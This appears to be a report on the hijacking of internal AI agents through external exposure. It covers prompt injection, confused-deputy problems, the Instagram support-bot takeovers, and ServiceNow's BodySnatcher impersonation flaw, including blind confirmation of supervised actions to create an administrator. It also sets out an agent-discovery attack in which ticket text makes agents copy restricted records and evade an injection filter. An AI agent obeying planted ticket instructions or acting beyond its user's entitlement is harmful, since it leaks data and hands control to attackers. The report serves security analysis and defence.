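# Hijacking of Internal AI Agents Exposed to External Attackers

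## What internal agents are and how outsiders come to reach them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a database query, an email client or a payment system. An internal agent is one that an organisation runs for its own work, with access to the organisation's systems. It might sort support requests, prepare purchase orders or look up customer records. Hijacking means making such an agent act for an attacker, with the agent's own rights or those of the user it serves. To do this, the attacker needs external exposure, meaning a way for someone outside the organisation to send the agent a request or a text that it will read. The agent's job often requires this exposure. A support agent, for example, has to read messages from customers.

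Six government cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom now treat this as a risk to plan for. Their joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to handle agents within their existing security programme, never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

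### A help-desk agent and its parts

Suppose a company puts an agent on its IT help desk. Employees write tickets to report that they cannot log in or that their email address has changed. The agent reads each ticket, looks up the employee's record and makes the change.

The language model at the centre of the help-desk agent only takes in and produces text. Its input holds the company's standing instructions, the ticket and a description of each available tool. When the model outputs a structured request to use a tool, the surrounding software runs that tool and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources by Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), describes this cycle. The agent's tools are functions of the company's account directory that find an employee, change an email address or reset a password.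 The directory accepts these commands only with a valid credential, and the company has stored one with the agent's software. The caller is whoever started the agent, which could be an employee signed in to the portal, a scheduled job, another agent, or a stranger who has found a way to submit a ticket.

With an ordinary self-service form, the person who asks for a change is usually also the person whose login the system checks. With an agent, as Surapani and colleagues point out, the user who asks, the program that picks the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that carries out the command may all be separate. The directory receives a valid credential and a well-formed command, but not the ticket behind the command.

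### Identity and rights

Two checks should happen before a ticket leads to a password reset. Authentication establishes who is making the request, as when an employee, Ana, signs in with her password and a code from her phone. Authorization determines what she may do. Ana may reset her own password but not the finance director's. A system can authenticate correctly but skip authorization. For example, the directory may recognise the help-desk agent and carry out a reset without any check on whether the ticket's writer was entitled to it.

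Least privilege, a principle that *LLM agents security duality* (2026) credits to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), means granting only the rights that a task needs. An agent that unlocks accounts doesn't need access to payroll records or the right to create administrators. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give two examples of breaches: a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings instead of only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also warn about when permissions are checked. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a support-ticket agent checks permissions only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component from another supplier and, because the agent still relies on its old decisions, can use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check for every request. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring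 agents that handle billing and refunds.

A static credential is a password, key or token that stays valid until someone changes it. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo observe in NIST's *Back to the Future* that giving an agent a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Such a key does not prove who is using it, so anyone who obtains a copy can call the service, and copies tend to be left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

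Delegation means passing on a task along with some of the authority to do it. Ana delegates her password reset to the help-desk agent, which may delegate part of the job to an agent that manages mailboxes. In a well-built system, no agent gains rights through delegation that the person or agent delegating to it lacks.

How much the help-desk agent can do for Ana depends on whose rights it uses. If the company gives the agent its own account, that account will probably need power over every employee's login, since any employee might write in. The directory will then let the agent make changes that Ana could never make herself. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the resulting error as the agent opening a resource that it is permitted to open but the user is not. In its example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks to see everyone's salary, and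 the agent, which has access, answers her.

Alternatively, the agent can work with Ana's rights, so that it can access only what she can access in the directory. This fixes the salary problem but does not stop hijacking. *DelegateGuard* (2026) notes that someone else can also induce an agent to use the authority it derives from its user. If Ana is an administrator, the attacker gains an administrator's rights. Actions are also harder to trace when the agent simply runs under Ana's login. NIST warns that the agent then impersonates her, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable. An agent identity, meaning an account or credential that belongs to one agent, is meant to fix this by allowing the agent's actions to be traced and limited separately from the user's.

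### Routes from outside

The most direct way for an outsider to reach an internal agent is through a public API, an address where other programs submit requests. The company may need one so that its website or an outside chat platform can pass messages to the agent, but anyone on the internet can then send requests to it too. Security therefore depends heavily on what the API requires before it forwards a request. If it requires only something that a stranger can look up or copy, a stranger who supplies it will be treated as an employee.

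In a customer chat channel, the company invites outsiders to talk to the agent. Meta did this with Instagram account recovery, which led in spring 2026 to real attacks much like the help-desk example. Attackers started a password reset on someone else's account and told Meta's AI support assistant to attach a new email address. According to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, the system sent the confirmation code and then a reset link to the new address. The account's real owner was not involved. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official.

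Security Affairs' *Instagram Account Hijacks Expose the Security Risks of AI-Powered Support* reports that TechCrunch verified that the mailbox shown in a hacker's video had received the code, and that a Meta spokesperson confirmed the company had fixed the flaw and was securing affected accounts. The scale is less certain. *Meta Support Chatbot Hands Over Instagram Accounts*, a page by the security vendor PointGuard AI, cites a SecurityWeek figure of up to 20,225 accounts and dates the first attacks to about 17 April. It says Meta detected the abuse on 31 May, but The Decoder dates the emergency fix to the evening of 29 May.

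The Decoder and PointGuard AI also explain the flaw differently. The Decoder stresses that a language model cannot reliably tell a harmless request from a malicious one, while PointGuard AI describes a bug in separate code that never checked whether the email address belonged to the account. If PointGuard AI is right, the attackers needed no clever wording, and even a model that resisted every trick would have changed the address when asked. Under either explanation, the system lacked a fixed check outside the model, such as a confirmation sent to the address already on file.

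Outsiders can also reach an agent indirectly, by writing something it will later read, such as a support ticket, an email or a proposed change to a public code project. Many help desks turn any email to the support address into a ticket, so the ticket queue contains text from strangers. Requiring a login to use the agent does not prevent this, because an employee or an automatic trigger legitimately starts the agent, which then reads the stranger's text as part of its task. Surapani and colleagues illustrate the general point with an email inbox, which is both a resource the company must control access to and a source of hostile instructions.

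Finally, outsiders can reach an internal agent through a partner's agent. A supplier's agent might query a manufacturer's purchasing agent about an order, or a payroll provider's agent might contact the help desk to confirm an employee's details. The company can secure its own systems and still be exposed to the partner's weaknesses, because anyone who takes over the partner's agent can send messages through a connection the company has approved.

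Two open standards make these connections easier to build. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects it to other agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi and Karim, 2026) calls these the vertical and horizontal layers. The help-desk agent could reach the account directory through MCP and the payroll provider's agent through A2A. Under A2A, an agent finds another through its agent card, a file that lists the agent's abilities, address and login requirements. It then sends a task and receives a result without seeing the other agent's model, memory or tools. Google launched A2A, the Linux Foundation has hosted it since 2025, and more than 150 organisations have adopted it. The protocol leaves many security choices to its implementers.

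### Ways to take an agent over

An attacker who can reach the agent can pose as someone whose requests it is set up to carry out, such as an employee, an administrator or another agent. The model may then help the attacker without making a mistake. For example, if a ticket reports that the finance director cannot log in, and the interface has marked the sender as the finance director, a reset is the correct response. The fault is in authentication, so a more cautious model would be of limited help.

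An attacker who cannot impersonate anyone can instead use prompt injection, which means planting text that the agent reads as data but follows as an instruction. This works because the model receives the company's instructions and the stranger's ticket as one body of text, and nothing in the model reliably keeps them apart. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, in which the attacker talks to the agent, from indirect injection, in which the attacker controls outside material that the agent processes. It cites an experiment in which attackers who adapted their texts to the defence they faced got past eight defences about half of the time. Those results are from 2025 or earlier and are weak evidence of how often an attack would succeed on a current model.

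EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025, showed that indirect injection could work against a real office product. A specially written email could make the assistant send out sensitive information without the recipient clicking anything. In second-order prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in stored content, and they take effect only later, when an agent working for someone else reads them. The attacker may have almost no rights in the system, because the attack relies on the rights that the agent, or the person it is serving, has when it reads the text.

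An attacker can also steal the agent's credential and bypass the agent. Someone with a copy of the help-desk agent's key can send commands directly to the directory without passing through a model, so instructions to the model and filters on its input make no difference. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners consider keys most at risk when organisations keep them static, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists token theft as a separate threat from the manipulation of an agent that holds legitimate authority. The distinction matters for defence because making keys expire within minutes helps a lot against theft but very little against planted instructions.

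### The confused deputy

Long before language models, security engineers used the term "confused deputy" for a program whose authority is misused. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

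Hardy attributes the accident to the compiler having authority from two sources. It could write some files because the user could and others because of its own licence, but it had no way to specify which authority it was using for a given write. He adds that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody granted the licence. Similarly, an agent that has answered questions harmlessly for months can become unsafe when it receives the right to reset passwords.

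Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a specific file and grant the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler can write the output only to that file.

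The help-desk agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has authority over every account in the directory, and the caller chooses which account it acts on. The CyberSec Guru, a site quoted by The Decoder, called the Instagram takeovers a textbook case of this problem because the assistant could change email addresses that a stranger had no permission to change.

Language models add a difficulty that the compiler did not have. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes the classical problem as doubt about which party the deputy is serving, and the problem with an agent as doubt about what that party intended. If Ana asks the agent to deal with a ticket that contains an instruction, the agent cannot reliably tell whether she wants it to follow that instruction, even if it holds only her rights. Separating the two sources of authority, which would have saved the billing file, therefore solves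 only part of the problem.

### Why chains hide the requester

One agent can act as another's deputy. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an agent without permission for an action asks an agent that has it, and the second agent accepts the request as a sanctioned instruction. According to the paper, language models are particularly prone to this because their developers generally do not train them to question the authority behind an instruction.

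Suppose the company splits its help desk in two. A sorting agent reads every ticket but cannot change anything, and an account agent makes the changes but takes requests only from the sorting agent. An outsider can still reach the account agent, even though this split looks like least privilege. If a stranger emails a request to reset the finance director's password, the email becomes a ticket, the sorting agent passes the request on, and the account agent receives it from the only source it is supposed to accept. According to Lotfi and Karim, A2A does not carry identity across such hand-overs, so each agent can identify only its immediate caller. After two hand-overs, the system that must approve the task lacks both the original requester's identity and the delegation history.

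The same gap makes it harder to investigate an attack afterwards. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker misuses an over-privileged procurement agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted agent's name. At the split help desk, the directory's log would show the account agent resetting a password, which is its job. To find the stranger's email, an investigator would have to match that entry with the account agent's records and then with the sorting agent's, if anyone had kept them.

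## ServiceNow's BodySnatcher flaw: commanding internal agents with an employee's email address

ServiceNow sells a cloud platform that large organisations use to run their IT help desks and often parts of their HR and customer service. Each customer has its own copy of the platform, called an instance, with its own users and records. In October 2025, Aaron Costello, who leads security research at the cloud software security firm AppOmni, found that a stranger could give tasks to the AI agents inside a customer's instance. The stranger needed only the email address of someone with an account on that instance. AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-12420.

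Unlike the split help desk described above, which did not preserve the identity of the person making a request, ServiceNow's platform attached a requester to every message. However, the attacker could choose which name was attached, and the later steps then ran largely as ServiceNow had designed them.

The technical account comes from AppOmni, whose report includes the requests Costello used and screenshots of the results. ServiceNow credited him with the discovery and confirmed in the official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), that someone who had not logged in could impersonate another user and do whatever that user may do. The record's description does not mention using an agent to create an administrator, so that claim relies on Costello's demonstration.

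### A shared secret and an email address

ServiceNow had a chatbot, Virtual Agent, before it had AI agents. Virtual Agent matches what an employee wants to a "topic", a workflow that a developer has built for a task such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. It can only follow these prebuilt workflows. Many companies want their staff to use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams, so ServiceNow provides the Virtual Agent API, which accepts messages from outside programs. This lets an employee order a laptop from Slack without logging in to ServiceNow.

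All these outside programs send their messages to the same address and state which connector they are using. The connector, which ServiceNow calls a provider, is a settings record that determines how the platform checks and reads the message. It can hold a static credential that the program must present to authenticate itself. It can also identify the person using the program through "auto-linking", in which a script matches the outside user to a ServiceNow account. The conversation then runs under that account.

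This arrangement can be reasonable if only the company's own Slack integration knows the secret and Slack has already checked the employee's login. The email address alone doesn't prove who sent the message, so its reliability depends on the program that supplies it.

ServiceNow later added connectors that let AI agents outside the platform give tasks to agents inside it through the A2A protocol. According to AppOmni, the connectors arrived with version 5.0.24 of the Now Assist AI Agents application. ServiceNow shipped them with the same unchanging secret in every customer's instance, so anyone who learned the secret could use it against any customer whose connectors were active.

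The connectors also linked a caller to an account by email address alone, without asking for a second login factor such as a code from the employee's phone. Costello assumes that ServiceNow wanted to spare users an extra step. But the connectors relied on a secret that outsiders could know, so nothing confirmed that the email address belonged to the caller. Even if a customer required single sign-on and a second factor for every employee, those checks applied only to the normal login, and a caller could avoid them by using the connector.

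Costello considers the risk from these two errors alone "relatively minimal". The attacker could talk to the chatbot as any employee, but the chatbot offered only its fixed topics. Costello also found a way to make the platform pass a message to a human support worker, such as a request to create a contractor's account that appeared to come from an administrator. But the connectors sent all replies to a preset address that the attacker did not control, so a support worker who wrote back with a question would get no answer.

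### Why the login on the A2A interface did not help

ServiceNow required callers to log in with an existing ServiceNow account before using its interface for A2A requests. Costello writes that this requirement could not be bypassed. He then read the code that handled requests after login and found that the interface converted them into the format of the older Virtual Agent API and placed them in the chatbot's queue.

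An attacker could therefore write a request in the chatbot's format from the start and send it through the Virtual Agent API, which required only the shared secret and an email address, not a ServiceNow login. Both routes led to the same internal topic, which started AI agents.

To use the older route, Costello had to find out how the A2A interface labelled its data and which topic it called. ServiceNow had hidden the source code that held this information, but other scripts could still read its values, and an administrator of an instance could print all of the roughly one thousand values. An attacker would have needed administrator access only once, on any instance, to learn the format.

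The topic was also partly hidden, and customers who tried to open it in ServiceNow's design tool received a security error. Costello worked out how it operated from the underlying data. Where ServiceNow had closed off the code, he inferred what a function did from its name and context. In his reconstruction, the topic first records who is calling and what the caller wants. A planning routine then divides the request into smaller tasks and orders them, and the platform runs the chosen agent on each task.

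Costello found that the topic could start any active agent, deployed or not, as long as the calling user had the necessary permissions. People who worked with the platform generally believed that, outside testing, an agent could run only after someone had deployed it to a channel, such as a chat window, where the company had switched on the Now Assist feature. An administrator could therefore see that an agent had not been deployed anywhere and wrongly conclude that nobody could reach it. Customers had little chance of discovering the mistake because they could not open the topic in the design tool.

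The routine could be reached in two ways, and only one required a login. A check inside the routine, before it started an agent, would have covered both. But that check would have had to verify the caller's identity independently, because the account name attached to the conversation was already false.

### From no account to an administrator account

Costello wanted an attack that would work on any affected instance without knowledge of the customer's own agents. ServiceNow had made this possible by including sample agents with its AI application. One of them, the Record Management agent, had a tool that could create a record in any database table.

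ServiceNow's platform stores user accounts as records in one table and the roles assigned to users as records in another. An agent that can write to both tables can create an account and give it the administrator role. The sample agent and the built-in administrator role each had an internal identifier that was the same in every instance, so the attacker did not have to look them up at the target company.

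To assign the role, the tool also needed the new account's identifier, which the platform would generate only when it created the account. The attacker could not get the identifier from the agent's replies because they could not see them. Costello solved this by asking the agent to create the account and assign the role in a single request. The agent created the account and then used its identifier to assign the role.

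Costello sent the request under an administrator's email address. After two rounds of confirmation, the agent created the account and gave it the administrator role. He then set a password through the platform's ordinary "forgot password" function and logged in with full access to the instance.

The topic ran the agent with the impersonated user's permissions, so the email address of an employee with few rights should have given the attacker only those rights. The demonstration therefore needed an administrator's address, which is often easy to guess or find because many companies use one format for all their addresses.

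In Costello's demonstration, the attacker used an agent that ServiceNow had supplied to create a user account, so a company that strictly controlled who could build agents would have been just as exposed. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) instead reports that the researchers could create an AI agent with escalated privileges, and The Stack writes of attackers creating "rogue agents".

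Costello also argues that requiring single sign-on for the final login would not have protected customers. An attacker could have told the agent to change the login settings first, or to set up access to the data that required no login. Both are plausible for an agent that can write to any table, but his published demonstration covers only the new administrator account.

### Why supervised mode failed

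ServiceNow had put the Record Management agent's record-creation tool in supervised mode, which requires an agent to get confirmation before using a tool. When Costello's first request arrived, the agent prepared the new account, then stopped and asked whether to go ahead.

The agent addressed its question to the other party in the conversation, the attacker, but the question went to the preset reply address, so the attacker never saw it. The attacker could still answer, knowing that the question would come and what to reply. Costello found that waiting eight to ten seconds gave the agent enough time to ask. He then sent a short message telling it to proceed, and the agent created the account. It asked again before assigning the role, and he repeated the message.

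A confirmation step like this checks whether the person who assigned the task really wants the action. It can catch a misunderstanding, and it may also catch prompt injection, since a real administrator can refuse an unexpected request to create an account. But if the platform has mistaken an attacker for the administrator, the attacker can confirm the action, and the real administrator is never asked.

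The confirmation would have had to reach the administrator through a channel the caller did not control, such as a prompt on a registered phone or in a session the administrator had opened with a full login. The Instagram account recovery lacked a similar check.

ServiceNow's version was also weak because it accepted a general "proceed", whether or not the sender had read the question. If the agent had required the sender to repeat a one-time code from its question, Costello's blind reply would have failed. This would still be a weak defence by itself, because an attacker who could read the agent's replies could copy the code.

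Supervised mode can still help against other attacks. CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation* lists human supervision of powerful agents among the measures suggested by AppOmni's earlier research, in which planted text made one ServiceNow agent enlist another. In that attack, the person supervising the agents is a legitimate user and has a reason to object.

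### Affected versions, dates and fixes

Two ServiceNow applications needed updates, and AppOmni gives these version ranges:

| Application | Affected versions | First fixed versions |
|---|---|---|
| Now Assist AI Agents | 5.0.24 to 5.1.17, and 5.2.0 to 5.2.18 | 5.1.18 and 5.2.19 |
| Virtual Agent API | up to 3.15.1, and 4.0.0 to 4.0.3 | 3.15.2 and 4.0.4 |

ServiceNow's entry in the MITRE record gives the same fixed versions but lists 5.0.26 as the first affected version of Now Assist AI Agents. Neither company explains the difference. The difference matters only to customers on the two or so earliest releases, who should upgrade in any case.

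ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The rating reflects an attack that works over a network with little difficulty and requires no account and no action by a victim. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists ServiceNow's score but no CVSS 4.0 assessment by NIST. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a score of 9.8 under CVSS version 3.

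AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow acknowledged the report the same day. ServiceNow fixed the flaw and emailed its customers on 30 October. The public learned of it on 12 January 2026, when ServiceNow published the vulnerability record. The Stack notes that ServiceNow had kept its short advisory behind a customer portal until then. ServiceNow told Costello that it delayed publication to give customers who run the software on their own machines time to install the update. According to the MITRE record, ServiceNow had reserved the CVE number on 28 October, two days before the fix, although The Stack calls the number belated.

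ServiceNow's immediate repair was to replace the shared credentials and remove the Record Management agent from customers' instances. AppOmni says that customers in ServiceNow's cloud need not do anything, but ServiceNow's wording is a little more cautious. According to The Hacker News (2026), the October update went to "the majority of hosted instances", and the MITRE record lists separate updates for hosted customers "with unique configurations". Cloud customers with unusual set-ups therefore have reason to check their version numbers.

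Costello describes the two repairs as fixes for this one case. Replacing the credentials keeps out anyone who knows only the old secret, but it does not by itself change the practice of linking people by email address. A customer may have built its own connector on the same pattern, or its own agent with an equally broad tool. Costello told The Stack that in such cases the vendor can supply documentation and advice, but the customer has to put the safeguards in place.

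Costello's main recommendation is to require a second factor whenever a connector links an outside caller to an account. This would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage, even if the attacker had the secret. An administrator can select the stricter type of linking in the settings, but the connector's linking script must also contain the code that carries out the check. An administrator who changes only the setting may wrongly believe the connector is safe. Costello also advises companies to review agents before deployment and to switch off unused ones, since an attacker could use them just as well if they were still active.

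ServiceNow's advisory, quoted in Red Hot Cyber's *ServiceNow AI Vulnerability CVE-2025-12420* (2026), states that the company was not aware of any attacks using BodySnatcher against customer instances. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) entered "none" under exploitation in the vulnerability record on 14 January 2026. In July 2026, SecurityWeek's *Exploitation of ServiceNow Vulnerability Seen Days After Disclosure* reported that CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used contained only two ServiceNow flaws, both patched in 2024, so BodySnatcher was not among them.

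Any past use of the flaw would have been hard to spot, though. Costello told TechInformed that investigators cannot tell from the conversation logs whether someone had impersonated the user. They would see an administrator asking an agent to create an account and the agent doing so. To detect the fraud, they would have to compare the request's IP address with the administrator's usual one, or notice that a new administrator had an email address outside the company. The lack of evidence of past use is reassuring only to the extent that someone checked those details for the period before the fix.

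### The login flaw and the agent's share of the damage

Snyk's *ServiceNow's Virtual Agent Vulnerability Shows Why AI Security Needs Traditional AppSec Foundations* (2026) argues that familiar software errors caused the vulnerability and that the agent amplified them. Snyk sells tools for finding such errors, so the argument suits its business, but the technical details support it. Source-code scanners have long been able to find hardcoded passwords, and a design reviewer should have questioned why an email address was enough to identify an administrator.

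The attack also involved no prompt injection. As in the earlier example of the false finance director, the model made no mistake, because the platform had identified the caller as an administrator and administrators may create other administrators. Limiting the agent to its user's rights would not have helped, since the impersonated user already had all the rights the attacker wanted.

Without the agent, an attacker could still have impersonated employees, but Costello estimates that this would have led to little more than one-way phishing. That may understate the risk for some companies, because his report does not examine the topics that customers had built for their chatbots. A company with a topic for changing bank details, for example, might have had a serious problem before it installed any AI agent. His reasoning is convincing for a standard instance, because the old chatbot had no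 topic for creating administrators and a caller could not add one.

The agent removed that limit, although much of the danger came from its tool rather than the language model. An ordinary web form that created any record for anyone who gave an administrator's email address would have been just as bad. The model itself turned a plain-language description into two connected database changes and carried the new account's identifier from the first to the second. No developer had built a workflow for this combination. The model also made up for the attacker's inability to see replies, which had made the phishing route so weak.

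In its public record, ServiceNow describes the problem as impersonation, which is the login flaw, but categorizes it as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which fits the sample agent better. TechInformed recommends the description, which is more cautious than AppOmni's account, as the safest baseline for a company assessing its exposure. The description is accurate, since someone impersonating an administrator can create another administrator, but a reader could miss how easy the agent had made this.

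Requiring a second factor at the linking stage would have prevented the impersonation and everything that followed. Limiting the tool to a narrower task, such as creating support tickets, would have blocked this route to an administrator account, though not the impersonation itself. Costello, quoted by Snyk, wants both measures and says organisations should not give agents an unrestricted ability to create data on a platform. He reasons that the damage from any future login flaw will grow with the number of powerful agents a company has.

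### Was it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability?

AppOmni called BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven vulnerability uncovered to date", and the press repeated the claim. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* put it directly under the headline. The potential damage was certainly great, because a stranger could gain full control of a system that holds a company's internal records, without help from anyone inside, and repeat the attack on one customer after another. CISA's assessment in the vulnerability record supports this much, rating the technical impact as "total" and the attack as automatable.

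The superlative is harder to support because AppOmni does not define "AI-driven" or compare BodySnatcher with any other flaw. BodySnatcher qualifies if the term means that an AI agent carried out the damaging step, but it is a poor example if the term means that a weakness of AI made the attack possible, because the model worked as intended. The later Instagram takeovers also did more harm, though AppOmni could not have known about them in January.

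AppOmni also has a commercial interest in the claim. Its report ends with an advertisement for AgentGuard, its product for protecting ServiceNow agents. The first feature AppOmni lists is blocking injection attacks in real time, which would probably have done little here because the attacker's request contained no hidden instruction. AgentGuard's monitoring of unusual agent behaviour and AppOmni's separate configuration checks are more relevant, but AppOmni presents no test of either against BodySnatcher.

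The number of exposed companies is also uncertain. Costello told TechInformed that all ServiceNow customers were at risk because all of them received the sample agent. His own report is narrower, saying that the agent came with the AI application and that the secret worked where the connectors were active. Snyk mentions that 85 per cent of the Fortune 500 use ServiceNow, but this figure covers the whole platform. AppOmni gives a more relevant figure, that nearly half of its own Fortune 100 customers use Now Assist and Virtual Agent, but this doesn't show how many of them ran an affected version in October 2025.

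A later flaw in the same platform offers a comparison for BodySnatcher's severity. ServiceNow disclosed it in August 2026, and it could let a stranger run arbitrary code in certain circumstances. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18885* (2026) gives it the maximum score of 10. The disclosure came too late to refute a claim made in January. The flaw is in what ServiceNow calls its AI platform, but the published description is of code injection, a long-established type of attack, and mentions no agent. The difference between this score and BodySnatcher's 9.3 should not carry much weight, because ServiceNow lowered the BodySnatcher score on the grounds that only demonstration code was known to exist, and the two scores may not have been calculated on the same basis.

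## ServiceNow's agent discovery: a ticket that makes one agent enlist another

In November 2025, about two months before BodySnatcher became public, AppOmni published Costello's description of another way to misuse ServiceNow's agents, one that needs no false identity. An employee with almost no rights plants instructions in a ticket. When a properly logged-in administrator later asks an agent to deal with the ticket, the agent follows the instructions and gets a more powerful agent to do the parts it cannot do itself. Both agents work with the administrator's rights.

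### How one agent finds another

Agent discovery in Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI features, lets agents work together even if no developer has assigned their roles in a workflow beforehand. The platform picks a helper agent while a task is running, so a company may never have reviewed that combination of agents.

Discovery depends on three settings, and AppOmni found all of them on by default:

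- The language model must support discovery. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own Now LLM and Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- The agents must belong to the same team. When an administrator deploys several agents to one chat assistant, the platform puts them in one team automatically.
- Each agent must be marked as discoverable. The platform does this when someone publishes the agent.

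The last setting is easy to misread because ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* explains that a discoverable agent starts when it matches something a user has said, but doesn't mention that another agent's request can also start it.

In the background, the AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and assigns tasks. When it needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. The search covers only discoverable agents in the team that belongs to the chat channel where the conversation began. ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* describes the Orchestrator as helping agents that run into difficulty and as enforcing governance rules. In AppOmni's test, however, the Orchestrator supplied an agent to help with a task that the administrator had never requested.

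### The ticket test

Costello deployed two agents supplied by ServiceNow to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One categorises incidents (ServiceNow's term for reports of IT problems) and can read and summarise them. The other is the Record Management agent, which also appears in the BodySnatcher attack. AppOmni describes it here as able to read, create and update incidents and other task records.

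Costello then created a user who could write tickets but, under the platform's access rules, could not read anyone else's. His target was an existing ticket, INC0000001. Logged in as this user, he wrote a second ticket, INC0000002. In its description, he told any agent reading it to copy the first ticket's text into the second, claimed the agent had to do this to finish its real task, and suggested finding other agents if necessary.

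The trap did nothing until the administrator set the categorising agent to work on the new ticket. The attack then ran as follows, with a different person's rights applying at the start and end than in the middle:

| Step | Whose rights applied | Why the platform allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker writes INC0000002 | The attacker's | The attacker may create tickets |
| The categorising agent reads INC0000002 | The administrator's | The administrator may read every ticket |
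| The Record Management agent reads INC0000001 | The administrator's | The administrator may read every ticket |
| The Record Management agent copies the text into INC0000002 | The administrator's | The administrator may edit every ticket |
| The attacker opens INC0000002 | The attacker's | The attacker may read their own ticket |

ServiceNow's documentation page *Implement access control in AI agents* supports this account of the rights, stating that by default an agent runs as whoever invokes it, with that person's roles.

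### Why the access rules did not stop the leak

Every access check in the table gave the correct result. The rule on INC0000001 controlled who could open that record, but not who could read copies of its text. Once an agent had copied the text into INC0000002, that ticket's rule applied, and it allowed the ticket's author to read the text. To prevent the leak, the platform would have had to track where the text came from and refuse to write it into a ticket whose author could not open the original.

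Giving the agent only its user's rights did not help, because this user was an administrator and could open every ticket. Restricting the channel to administrators did not help either, because Costello's attacker never needed to start an agent, and the restriction ensured that whoever did start one would have extensive rights. ServiceNow warns that customers often mistake an agent's access list for a limit on what the agent can do, when the list only controls who may start it. Under a newer ServiceNow default, newly activated instances refuse access to any agent without an explicit access list. This would not have stopped the attack, because it also only controls who may start an agent.

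Role masking comes closer. It limits an agent to the roles that the user holds and an administrator has approved for that agent. Without it, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, an agent inherits all the roles of the user who triggers it. If a company approved only the roles needed for handling incidents, the Record Management agent could not create another administrator, even when an administrator triggered it. It could still copy one ticket into another, because reading and updating tickets is its job. ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent* now requires masking for agents that run with the user's rights, although administrators with elevated access can override the requirement.

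### Further tests and the injection filter

Costello also got an agent to assign roles to a malicious user, including the administrator role. On an instance that could send email, he got agents to email the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni reports both results without giving the steps or the number of failed attempts, and it doesn't identify the agent that assigned the roles. In this report, AppOmni describes the Record Management agent as reaching only task records, which would not normally include role assignments, but in the BodySnatcher report the same agent has a tool that can write to any table.

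ServiceNow's prompt injection protection, Now Assist Guardian, was on throughout the tests. ServiceNow's *Agentic AI security and governance* describes it as a small language model that monitors AI interactions for injection attempts, offensive content and sensitive topics. Costello's tests show that an attacker could get past it in 2025, but not how often, or whether the same is true of later versions.

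This kind of filtering is difficult on a help desk, where tickets are supposed to contain requests. An employee might legitimately ask for the details of an earlier ticket to be added to a new one. Whether that is harmless depends on who wrote the new ticket and whether that person is allowed to read the earlier one, and the filter can't determine either from the wording alone.

### ServiceNow's reply

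According to AppOmni, ServiceNow's security staff told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and the company updated its documentation to explain it better. The Hacker News reports the same reply and adds that the updated documentation states the risks of these settings more clearly.

TechTarget later wrote that the agents were vulnerable when "configured incorrectly", which makes the problem sound like the customers' mistake. That is unfair to customers who left agent discovery at ServiceNow's default settings. Costello told The Hacker News that the behaviour was not a bug in the AI and resulted from default options that are easy to overlook.

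The attack needed more than the defaults. AppOmni says it works only if the agents' tools can run without supervision. In the BodySnatcher attack, the Record Management agent's record-creation tool asked for confirmation. AppOmni does not say in its November report whether the tools in the ticket test ran unsupervised as supplied or because Costello had changed them. The company using ServiceNow must also have put the agents into use. According to ServiceNow's *Important considerations for using Now Assist for IT Service Management*, customers have to duplicate a supplied help-desk workflow and activate its agents before it can run autonomously.

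Costello told The Hacker News that companies not closely examining their settings are "likely already at risk", which is a broader claim than his test supports. A company is exposed if privileged staff use an agent that reads other people's text, and that agent is on the same team as one that can use powerful tools without approval. This setup may be common, but AppOmni gives no figures. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agent products, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

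### Supervised mode
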